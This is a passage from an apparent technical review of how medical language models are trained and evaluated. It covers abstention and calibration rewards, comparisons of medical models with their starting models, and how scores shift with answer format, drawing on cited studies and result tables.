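Choosing between finished models by accuracy also favours guessing over abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up by the group behind the proof, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

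The group also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each wrong answer.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers in advance helps, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question and found that models abstained more as the penalty rose. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 without the safeguard all scored below the zero they would have received by never answering. The questions tested general knowledge, and all four models date from 2025.

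### Confidence in medical models

A confidence threshold of 75% is useful only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had six models answer 2,000 MedMCQA questions and rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with a calibration error of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate, at 90.4%, but was overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.060 and an accuracy of 88.6%. Calibration varied more by subject than among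 these three models, with the average error ranging from 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The exact ranking of subjects is uncertain because each specialty had only 100 questions.

The small models that developers usually start from are less well calibrated. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) reports calibration errors on MedQA of more than 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaMed's starting model, and less than 10% for GPT-4o. The probability of the answer token predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did.

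A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless for deciding when it should abstain. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of the Chinese nurse licensing examination, counted a confidence score of 8 or more as high. GPT-4o gave high confidence to 232 of its 237 answers, including 67 of the 71 wrong ones. A rule that withheld every answer below 8 would have caught four errors.

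It is less clear whether reinforcement learning causes poor calibration in medical models, because the direct tests were not on medical questions. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO gave about 3% better accuracy than supervised fine-tuning but left most confidence scores close to 1, where they had been before training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error to about 7% on commonsense questions. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO-style training made calibration worse in mathematics models.

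*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) attributes overconfidence partly to the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When models were trained to predict outcomes that depended partly on chance, this step made their probabilities too extreme, and removing it solved the problem. Many medical outcomes also depend partly on chance. Fleming-R1's version of GRPO happens to omit this step.

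### Adding "I don't know" to the reward

The obvious repair is to offer an abstain option and make it worth something. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did this with MedMCQA and GRPO. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a reward *r* that they varied. Answering then pays when confidence exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. The results below are percentages of right, wrong and abstained answers:

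| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, it only matches the average score of a blind guess among four options, so abstaining never beats answering, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it gave up almost as many right answers as wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point, this trade is worthwhile when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.9 points, which seems a low bar in medicine. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage point is roughly one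 question.

Granite abstained on everything, although it had been getting nearly half the questions right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how such a collapse can happen. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it can solve. Once the model rarely answers, it gets little feedback that could reverse the change, and the usual term that keeps it near its starting point also weakens. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in their experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve.

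GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty size a developer has chosen. If seven of eight replies abstain and one answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, the effective confidence threshold for answering is 50%, even if the developer intended 75% or 90%.

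Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and report its confidence, with a reward for accurate confidence. The hospital then chooses a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of reward for a clinical agent. The reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence if the answer is right, and the logarithm of one minus the confidence if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore loses about 0.7 points at 50% confidence and 4.6 points at 99%. Reporting confidence allows a different threshold for each task without retraining, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds.

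Choosing these values is hard because abstaining can itself cause harm. Wu and colleagues found that a doctor doing nothing would create potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases. The rates for the AI systems they tested ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, so even the worst was safer than doing nothing. If abstaining loses *a* points, the break-even confidence drops to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3 and *a* = 1, it is 50% instead of 75%. The right value of *a* depends on what happens next. Abstaining does little harm if a doctor picks up the case within minutes, but it could seriously harm a patient alone at home with chest pain. *IatroBench* (2026) accounts for this by scoring harm from omissions separately and giving the most urgent emergencies four times the weight of cases where caution is the right response.

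### Right letters and unsound explanations

Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer matters for safety when a clinician reads the explanation. In the Med-RLVR example, a doctor who followed the model's explanation instead of its chosen answer would have given a beta-blocker to a man with asthma.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) looked for such gaps by having models answer a MedQA question, then make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different, specified option correct. In one successful example, a patient weighing 50 kg needed 1,500 units of heparin, and the model made 3,000 units correct by changing the weight to 100 kg. In a failed example, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with bowel inflammation, which did not change the correct answer.

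MedGemma 27B, the best of the six models, answered 87.1% of the 150 questions correctly but produced a valid change to the case for only 63.3%. Across all six models, the rate of valid changes was 25.3%. These results suggest, but don't show, that the original reasoning was wrong, because rewriting a case is a different skill, some target options may not be reachable by a small change, and language models judged the changes without any check by clinicians. A developer can reward the reasoning as well as the chosen answer, but then needs a reliable way to grade the reasoning, which the answer key was supposed to make unnecessary.

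### Options and facts supplied in advance

A list of options also hides errors of omission. If the right drug is one of the options, the model doesn't have to come up with it unprompted. In Wu and colleagues' cases, the models had to write their own recommendations, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Nearly all the models scored higher on the appropriateness of the actions they recommended than on the completeness of their lists.

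The models may have left out some actions to be brief. General-purpose models did better when prompted to be thorough, so they could evidently name some of the actions they had omitted. Wu and colleagues also didn't run the same cases with answer options, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how much a list would have helped. Still, a multiple-choice reward gives a model no practice in the part of the task where most of the severe errors occurred.

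Adding more options, or "none of the above", changes little, because the model still only has to recognise the right answer whenever it is listed.

The facts in the case help the model similarly, because the examiner has already decided that the trip to Cancun matters and that the urine culture is worth reporting. Training only on complete cases never rewards a model for noticing that something is missing.

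Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models abstain when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They had GPT-4.1-mini delete key details from questions in MedQA and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. Human annotators thought abstaining was the right response to 78% of the altered questions they reviewed. Models abstained in only 13% of the cases that called for it, though 71% of their abstentions were justified. Adding an abstain option made models more uncertain than deleting the details did. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on.

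A developer could train a model on altered cases like these, with "not enough information" as the right answer. The model might then learn to detect that information is missing, but it would not learn which question to ask the patient. To learn that, it needs to be able to ask questions during training, as it can with ProMed's simulated patients.

### What the reward does well

The answer key is still a reasonable source of training signal. It is cheap, consistent and hard to dispute: critics can't easily accuse a developer who reports 76% on MedQA of choosing a lenient judge. Harm ratings are easier to dispute, as the radiology raters and the jury of models showed. A noisy harm score could also make a model worse, because reinforcement learning would also optimise for the rater's mistakes.

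Safety also requires knowledge. A model can't avoid a drug interaction it has never learned about, and calibration may depend partly on knowledge. In Boie and colleagues' tests, the full GPT-5 was more accurate and better calibrated than its two smaller versions.

Multiple-choice scores are more useful for ruling a model out than for approving it. One of Zhang and colleagues' training questions describes a pregnant woman with a urinary infection and offers five drugs, of which nitrofurantoin is the right one. A model that can't pick nitrofurantoin from the list is unlikely to think of it unprompted. But even a model that picks it might not ask a real patient whether she is pregnant, since the question already states this.

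## Whether medical training helps beyond examination questions

Most of the gains described so far are on examination questions. To find out whether they carry over to other clinical work, researchers give a medical model and its starting model the same task and compare the scores. The results are mixed, and the same medical model can score higher than its starting model on one test built from hospital records and lower on another.

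### Early comparisons with starting models

The first careful comparisons tested models built before reinforcement learning became common, mainly by continued pretraining on medical text. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) extended their 2024 comparison. They paired ten medical language models with the models they were built from, mostly versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and tested them on 22 sets of questions. In eight of the sets, a model had to read clinical notes and decide, for example, whether a statement followed from a note, whether the patient had asthma, or what an abbreviation stood for.

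With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better than their starting models in 26.7% of the comparisons on clinical notes, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. Fine-tuning both models of each pair on a task's own training data instead gave the medical models a slight lead on medical knowledge questions, averaging 1.6%, but no lead on the notes.

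Two details of the method make these results more convincing. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a single shared prompt had made the medical models look better than they were. In the tests without fine-tuning, they generated answers both freely and with the output restricted to the option letters. In the restricted runs, a medical model couldn't lose points for rambling or wrongly formatted answers.

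Developers had reported better results partly because their tests were less rigorous. Of the seven papers that introduced these medical language models, three did not compare the new model with the one it was trained from, and none tested whether the improvement could be due to chance.

In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 biomedical models with the models they were trained from on six clinical tasks. Eleven of the biomedical models did worse. The researchers point out that earlier favourable results came mostly from multiple-choice tests.

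Jeong and colleagues compared models from 2023 and 2024, none of which was trained to reason at length. Reasoning models such as AlphaMed and HuatuoGPT-o1 therefore needed a separate comparison.

### Examination questions and hospital decisions

In tests by Ren and colleagues, twelve of the thirteen medical models had average scores on examination-style questions that were 4% to 19% higher than those of their starting models. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, appears to have a faulty public release. The models improved most on questions like those used in training. AlphaMed, for example, rose from 0.518 to 0.705 on MedQA but only from 0.776 to 0.785 on PubMedQA. On the Chinese JMED cases, nine of the thirteen did worse than their starting models. Ren and colleagues attribute this to training data that was mostly in English.

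They then built MR-Bench to test decisions about real patients. It uses 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified patient records, with 250 from each of four periods so that the test covers changes in medical practice. GPT-4o shortened the diagnosis titles and extracted the history of the present illness, past illnesses, allergies, and the drugs the patient was taking on admission from the notes. The model being tested doesn't see the discharge summary, which could reveal the treatment.

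The medication task leaves out part of the prescription list, and the model picks the missing part from eight options. In the procedure task, the model picks the procedures the patient had, and the wrong options are procedures other patients had.

The table shows the average scores of each starting model and the medical model built on it:

| Medical model | Starting model | Examination questions | MR-Bench |
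|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.440 → 0.516 (+17%) | 0.371 → 0.269 (−27%) |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.546 → 0.598 (+10%) | 0.404 → 0.391 (−3%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.546 → 0.584 (+7%) | 0.404 → 0.410 (+1%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.515 → 0.578 (+12%) | 0.285 → 0.373 (+31%) |
| AlphaMed-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.515 → 0.590 (+15%) | 0.285 → 0.371 (+30%) |
| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.515 → 0.613 (+19%) | 0.285 → 0.397 (+40%) |
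| MedS³-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.515 → 0.585 (+14%) | 0.285 → 0.433 (+52%) |
| Med42-v2-8B | Llama 3 8B | 0.513 → 0.540 (+5%) | 0.299 → 0.417 (+40%) |

All nine medical models built on Llama improved on both tests, including four not shown in the table. The percentage gains on MR-Bench are large partly because Llama started so low. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.153 on the medication task, where guessing at random among eight options would score 0.125 if one were correct. The best of the nine, MedS³-8B, only reached the level of the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.436.

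HuatuoGPT-o1 shows the effect of the starting model most clearly, because its developers gave a Llama model and a Qwen model the same training. The Llama version improved by 31% on MR-Bench and the Qwen version by 1%, but the Qwen version still scored higher. Much of the Llama models' gain may therefore be general ability that Qwen2.5 already had, such as working through a long case and weighing eight options. Ren and colleagues also suspect that training data taken from examinations or written by other models doesn't reflect the complexity of hospital records.

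A large gain on examinations didn't predict a large gain on MR-Bench either. AdaThink-Med, one of the four Llama-based models missing from the table, improved by 4% on examination questions but by 41% on MR-Bench. BioMed-R1 improved by 19% on examination questions and 40% on MR-Bench.

Most of MedGemma's loss came from the procedure task, where its score fell from 0.504 to 0.324. Its medication score fell from 0.237 to 0.214. A procedure question can have several right options, so a model that usually answers with one letter could get it wrong even if it recognised the right procedures. The accuracy figures don't show whether this happened.

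MR-Bench is a multiple-choice test. AlphaMed's improvement on it suggests that gains from training with a multiple-choice reward can carry over to unfamiliar questions about real patients, at least when the model still picks its answer from a list. The improvement provides little evidence about whether AlphaMed could write a treatment plan.

The answer key is also a record of what the hospital did. A model is marked wrong if it picks a different antibiotic that would have worked as well, and if the doctor made a poor choice, the model has to repeat it to be marked right. Without doctors' scores on the same cases, we can't tell how close a good clinician would come to a score of 1.

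### Reading and calculating with vital signs

Some clinical tasks have answers that nobody could dispute, such as when a patient's heart rate was highest. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, wrote more than 1,400 questions of this kind about the vital signs of 200 emergency patients, each with between one and 50 sets of readings. A program computed the answers. The questions cover four skills:

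- Lookup: finding one value, such as the temperature at a given time.
- Arithmetic: calculating, for example, mean arterial pressure from the two blood pressure values.
- Comparison: finding the time when a value was highest or lowest, or first crossed a threshold.
- Counting: finding how many readings meet a condition, such as a fast heart rate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 17 models, including six medical models and their starting models. The table gives the percentage of right answers when the readings came as a tidy structured list, with the starting model's score first:

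| Medical model (starting model) | Lookup | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B (Gemma 3 4B) | 100 → 97.5 | 79.2 → 71.3 | 63.5 → 1.6 | 41.8 → 15.9 |
| MediPhi (Phi-3.5-mini) | 98.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 22.0 | 53.3 → 29.5 | 55.2 → 15.9 |
| Meditron3 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 100 → 98.3 | 89.2 → 83.3 | 67.4 → 36.3 | 60.2 → 50.3 |
| Meditron3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.0 → 75.8 | 60.8 → 43.3 | 18.4 → 2.4 | 15.9 → 15.4 |
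| UltraMedical (Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.0 → 89.6 | 60.8 → 66.7 | 18.4 → 27.2 | 15.9 → 31.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.0 → 97.1 | 60.8 → 59.8 | 18.4 → 49.6 | 15.9 → 35.3 |

The first four medical models did worse than their starting models on every skill. The gap for MediPhi may be exaggerated, because Nguyen and colleagues ran its starting model, Phi-3.5-mini, in a reasoning mode. UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, which were trained on worked reasoning, did much better than Llama on comparison and counting. This makes sense, since both skills require going through the list and keeping track of earlier items. Reasoning mode also raised the comparison score of Qwen3-8B, which had no medical training, from 71.3% to 94.3%, but its counting score stayed at 76.6%.

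MedGemma's 1.6% on comparison questions is suspiciously low, because picking one of the patient's readings at random would give the right answer at least 2% of the time, and more often for patients with fewer than 50 readings. MedGemma can evidently read the list, since it finds the temperature at a given time in 97.5% of cases. But only comparison questions require a date and time in an exact format, inside a block of structured text. MedGemma may have given the highest heart rate instead of the time, or written the time in a form that the marking program rejected. Its decline in counting is harder to explain this way, because the answer is a plain number, as it is in lookup.

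Most of the benefit of training on worked reasoning disappeared when the same readings appeared in the style of real clinical notes. Nguyen and colleagues took the wording from published notes and filled in values from their own patients. In this format, UltraMedical did worse than Llama on all four skills. HuatuoGPT-o1 kept a small lead over Llama on comparison (27.9% against 25.5%) and counting (25.9% against 20.9%), but its arithmetic score fell to 52.2%, below Llama's 66.3%.

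The notes were about twice as long as the structured lists, which may account for part of the drop. In a separate test on short, uniform sentences, Nguyen and colleagues found that abbreviations and missing units were the main causes of counting errors, while changes in order or punctuation had little effect. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 59.7% to 44.8% when measurements were written like "HR 88" instead of "heart rate 88 bpm".

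### Questions about record tables

Hospitals also keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each measurement, bill or prescription. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) tested eleven general-purpose and nine medical models on eleven tasks with such tables. Seven tasks, such as adding up one patient's temperature readings, need only the data. The other four, such as predicting from laboratory results whether a patient died in hospital, also need medical knowledge. Each task had 100 questions from synthetic records and 100 from real intensive care records.

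On the synthetic records, Gemini 2.5 answered 92% of the counting questions and 83% of the sums correctly. The best medical model, CancerLLM, answered 20% and 15% correctly. No medical model ranked in the top three on any task.

This is weak evidence that medical training made the models worse, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare each medical model with the model it was trained from, and most of the medical models were older and much smaller than the best general-purpose ones. General-purpose models of a similar size also scored poorly. Qwen-7B got 4% of the counting questions right, fewer than several medical models with 13 billion parameters. Among the largest open models, the general-purpose Qwen-72B scored 27% on counting and the medical Med42-70B scored 18%, a smaller gap than in the comparison with Gemini.

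Many of the medical models' results are missing. Yang and colleagues report "no valid output" for all nine medical models on all four tasks that need medical knowledge, and one of them, Huatuo, produced nothing valid on any of the eleven tasks. Even Gemini 2.5 has no valid output on two of the knowledge tasks. All the scores reported for these four tasks are between 51% and 59%, where chance is 50%. It would be odd if no model had scored slightly below chance, so some of the missing results may be predictions that were readable but poor.

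The prompts also discouraged step-by-step reasoning by telling the models to return only a number or a label, without explanation. A model that can't reason before it replies then has to average several temperatures without intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues' method, EHRMaster, has the model plan the calculation and write a short program for it. This raised Gemini 1.5's score from 32% to 96% on counting and from 21% to 94% on sums. Its score for predicting deaths rose only from 55.6% to 62.3%, since a program that does the arithmetic doesn't help the model recognise which laboratory results are dangerous.

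### When step-by-step prompts hurt

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps with clinical text in general, using 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks use patient records, case reports and online consultations, and include extracting findings, assigning codes, classifying diseases, answering questions and summarising. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to reason step by step first.

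Step-by-step prompts lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. The score combines accuracy, F1 and a measure of word overlap, so it isn't the percentage of correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 82, fell from 44.8 to 43.3, and GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7. The other thirteen models gained at most 2.2 points. Weaker models generally lost more, with the bottom fifth losing about 10% of their scores and the top fifth about 6%. Four other pairs of prompts, tried on four models, showed the same pattern.

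Wu, Xie and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning to explain the loss. The loss was larger on cases where a model had reasoned at greater length. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, even though harder cases usually lead to longer reasoning, because the comparison used the same cases with and without reasoning. The loss was smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical terms in the patient's record. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, which also caused trouble in the tests on vital signs.

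A judge model then checked the reasoning on three tasks that used hospital records. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's replies and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. A clinician who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the judge and noticed that models sometimes treated a past illness as a current one. This suggests how extra reasoning can hurt a reading task. If the task is to list the patient's current conditions, the answer is already in the note, and each additional sentence of reasoning could add a claim the note doesn't support.

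The paper's title makes the problem sound more general than the results suggest. Several of the tested models have a trained reasoning mode and generally did better with it. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 with its reasoning mode and 33.9 without it, and Qwen3-32B scored 41.0 and 39.3. Asking the models to explain their steps lowered all four scores. So learned reasoning seems to help even with clinical text, while asking for a visible explanation usually lowers scores by a few points. One reason may be that a model is more likely to put its final answer in the wrong form after a long explanation.

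### Where frontier models stand

The best general-purpose models do much better than the small medical models on most of these tasks, though not on all of them by the same margin:

| Test | Frontier model | Best medical model tested |
|---|---|---|
| MR-Bench, average accuracy (Ren and colleagues) | GPT-5: 0.641 | MedS³-8B: 0.433 |
| Counting in note-style records (Nguyen and colleagues) | GPT-5: 62.2% | Meditron3 (Qwen2.5-7B): 44.3% |
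| 87 clinical text tasks (Wu, Xie and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44.8 | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B: 41.0 |

These frontier models all date from 2025, and their successors probably score higher. Even so, GPT-5 miscounted in more than a third of the note-style questions, though a short program can count perfectly once it has the numbers. Medically trained models can also lead on particular tests, as KMed-31B did on the hard part of HealthBench.

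Two studies from 2026 compared newer frontier models with commercial tools made for clinicians. The first came from a team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. An early version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 1,000 benchmark questions. According to a news report in JMIR, a medical informatics journal, reviewers objected to relying on these benchmarks and on AI judges. General-purpose models may have seen the answers during training, and the AI judges may have favoured answers from models like themselves.

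The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, therefore added 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve clinicians rated the answers, three per answer, without knowing which system had written them. The team also switched to newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). According to TechTarget, the general-purpose models did better than both clinical tools in all three parts of the study.

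On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, GPT 94.2%, Claude 90.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence.

The second study used more questions and more physicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence with 187 from HealthBench. In a blinded comparison, 149 physicians judged OpenEvidence's answers against those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each on questions from their own specialty. iatroX, a clinical software vendor, says in *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* that the two studies reached opposite conclusions, which would put OpenEvidence ahead in this one.

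The source of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. The NYU questions came from physicians using a general-purpose model inside the hospital's own system, and the questions in the second study came from users of OpenEvidence. People tend to ask a tool the kind of question it answers well, so each study may have favoured the kind of tool its questions came from.

Neither study shows whether medical training helps, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are finished products and neither study compared them with their starting models. A difference could come from the underlying model, the medical sources a product searches, or how it presents answers.

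### Lost ability or unreadable answers

ClinicalGPT-R1 was the one model that did worse on examination questions in Ren and colleagues' comparison. When they asked it how to stop a cough, it gave reasonable advice, but then repeated itself, invented further questions and discussed the sodium–potassium pump and a problem in set theory. Its low score of 0.078 on JMED is therefore a poor measure of its medical knowledge. A hospital couldn't use such a model, but the developer would need to repair its output rather than teach it more medicine.

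Most cases are less obvious. The results of Wu, Xie and colleagues make it possible to compare several medical models with their starting models on the 87 clinical text tasks. These are rounded average scores for answers without an explanation:

| Starting model | Score | Medical model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | MedGemma 4B | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40 | MedGemma 27B | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 30 |
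| Qwen2.5-72B | 42 | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | UltraMedical 8B | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 34 |

These results are almost the reverse of those on MR-Bench, where MedGemma 4B lost more than a quarter of its score and UltraMedical gained 44% over Llama. Here MedGemma 4B keeps up with its starting model and UltraMedical loses about a third. Both tests draw on real patient records, so a general inability to read records can't explain both results. The answer format is a more likely explanation. MR-Bench uses lettered answers, as examination questions do, while the text tasks require lists of findings, codes, labels and summaries, each in its own format. Training on questions with one short answer may have made UltraMedical worse at following unusual instructions. The tasks also differ in language and content,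 so only a test that changes just the format could confirm this.

For some subtasks, the evidence is good enough to separate the two causes. Medical training fairly reliably improves scores on English examination questions, and Ren and colleagues marked answers leniently enough that the gain is unlikely to come only from how the medical models format their answers. In a test of 18 models, Peng and colleagues likewise found that medical models tended to do better on diagnosis, while large general-purpose models did better on decision support, dialogue and summaries, but they didn't compare the medical models with their starting models. Medical training improved the selection of drugs and procedures from a list when the starting model was weak, but hardly at all when it was Qwen2.5.

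Jeong and colleagues fitted the prompt to each model and tested both restricted and free output, so the losses they found on clinical notes are probably real. Those models were older, though, and trained mostly on medical text. Counting also seems to suffer in models with little reasoning training. MedGemma gave readable numbers elsewhere in the same test, so output format probably doesn't explain its poor counting. HuatuoGPT-o1 and UltraMedical improved at comparing and counting, but mainly when the records were tidy.

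MedGemma's near-zero score on comparison, its losses on procedures and the blanks in EHRStruct are more doubtful. Incomplete replies are a related problem, because a score based on them mostly measures whether the model finishes its answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues checked the reasoning on three record-based tasks, and the judge model found 96.8% of replies from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, to be incomplete, compared with 0.2% for GPT-4o.

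Developers could settle many of these cases by reporting the share of unreadable answers alongside accuracy, and by repeating the test with the output restricted to valid answers. If the medical model then scores as well as the model it was trained from, the problem was the format, and a little further training may fix it. Yang and colleagues improved Qwen-7B considerably on their table tasks with only 30 examples per task, far too few to teach it much medicine.

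## How results change when the question or the answer format changes

To find out whether answer format explains results like UltraMedical's, researchers keep the medical problem fixed and change only how they present it. They also make edits that do change the right answer, to see whether the model notices. In the case of the man with painful urination, the possible changes look like this:

- **Another answer format.** The model has to name the diagnosis in words, or give a ranked list, instead of choosing a letter. The diagnosis should stay the same.
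- **An edit that should not alter the answer.** The options appear in a different order, or the case mentions the man's race. The model should still choose chlamydia.
- **An edit that should alter the answer.** "None of the other answers" replaces chlamydia among the options. The model should now choose that.

### The same question in three answer formats

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 existing models with answers in three formats: an option letter, a short text or a ranked list. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro, and a language model rewrote them without options where that was possible. A judge model marked the short texts and lists because exact matching was far too strict. On short text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.9% with exact matching and 49.2% with the judge.

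These are average scores in percent. The last five models all come from Qwen2.5-7B or are that model:

| Model | Option letter | Short text | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.7 | 47.0 | 61.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.0 | 47.6 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 37.1 | 43.2 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| m1-7B | 39.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
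| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 17.8 | 3.8 | 35.7 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| The researchers' own model, RL on option letters | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. A list counts as right if the correct answer is anywhere in it, and the short-text and list tests leave out questions that can't be converted to those formats.

In the last two rows, AlphaMed and the researchers' own model score almost the same with answer options, but without them only AlphaMed's score drops sharply. This is puzzling because both models started from Qwen2.5-7B, were trained on the same questions and were rewarded for choosing the right letter.

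AlphaMed probably hasn't lost its medical knowledge. Its short-text score rose from 9.5% to 24.5%, without further training, when the prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step. HuatuoGPT-o1 is an even clearer case, scoring 3.8% on short text and 35.7% on lists. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that this model often didn't follow the required format and wrote answers their program couldn't read.

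They suggest two reasons for the contrast between AlphaMed and their own model, but their follow-up tests support neither. The first is that AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps, and the second is that their own reward also included points for correct formatting. Their model's option-letter score was 39.3% originally, 40.0% with twice the training, and 39.6% without the formatting points. They report that these changes had little effect on performance in general.

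Another possibility is that AlphaMed learned a habit tied to its own training prompt, under which it was rewarded only for a boxed letter. The researchers trained their model on prompts from the set they wrote for the study, while AlphaMed's developers had used their own. This fits the jump in scores after a small change to the prompt, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

The researchers' model also showed little sign of generalising across formats. After training on letter answers, it scored three points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on short text and no higher on lists. Even its gain on letters was partly due to formatting. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.4% on letters, below the 17% or so expected from random guessing on these four tests, and a step-by-step prompt alone raised that to 31.2%. The training itself added only about eight points more.

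### Which training method copes better with new formats

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on each answer format, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores for option letters, short text and lists, in that order:

| Format used in training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 39.6 / 48.0 / 57.7 | 39.3 / 46.3 / 40.1 |
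| Short text | 37.7 / 46.6 / 51.2 | 36.8 / 25.2 / 3.6 |
| Ranked lists | 10.7 / 1.2 / 48.9 | 18–22 / 19–30 / 57–62 |

The ranges in the last cell cover three models with different rewards.

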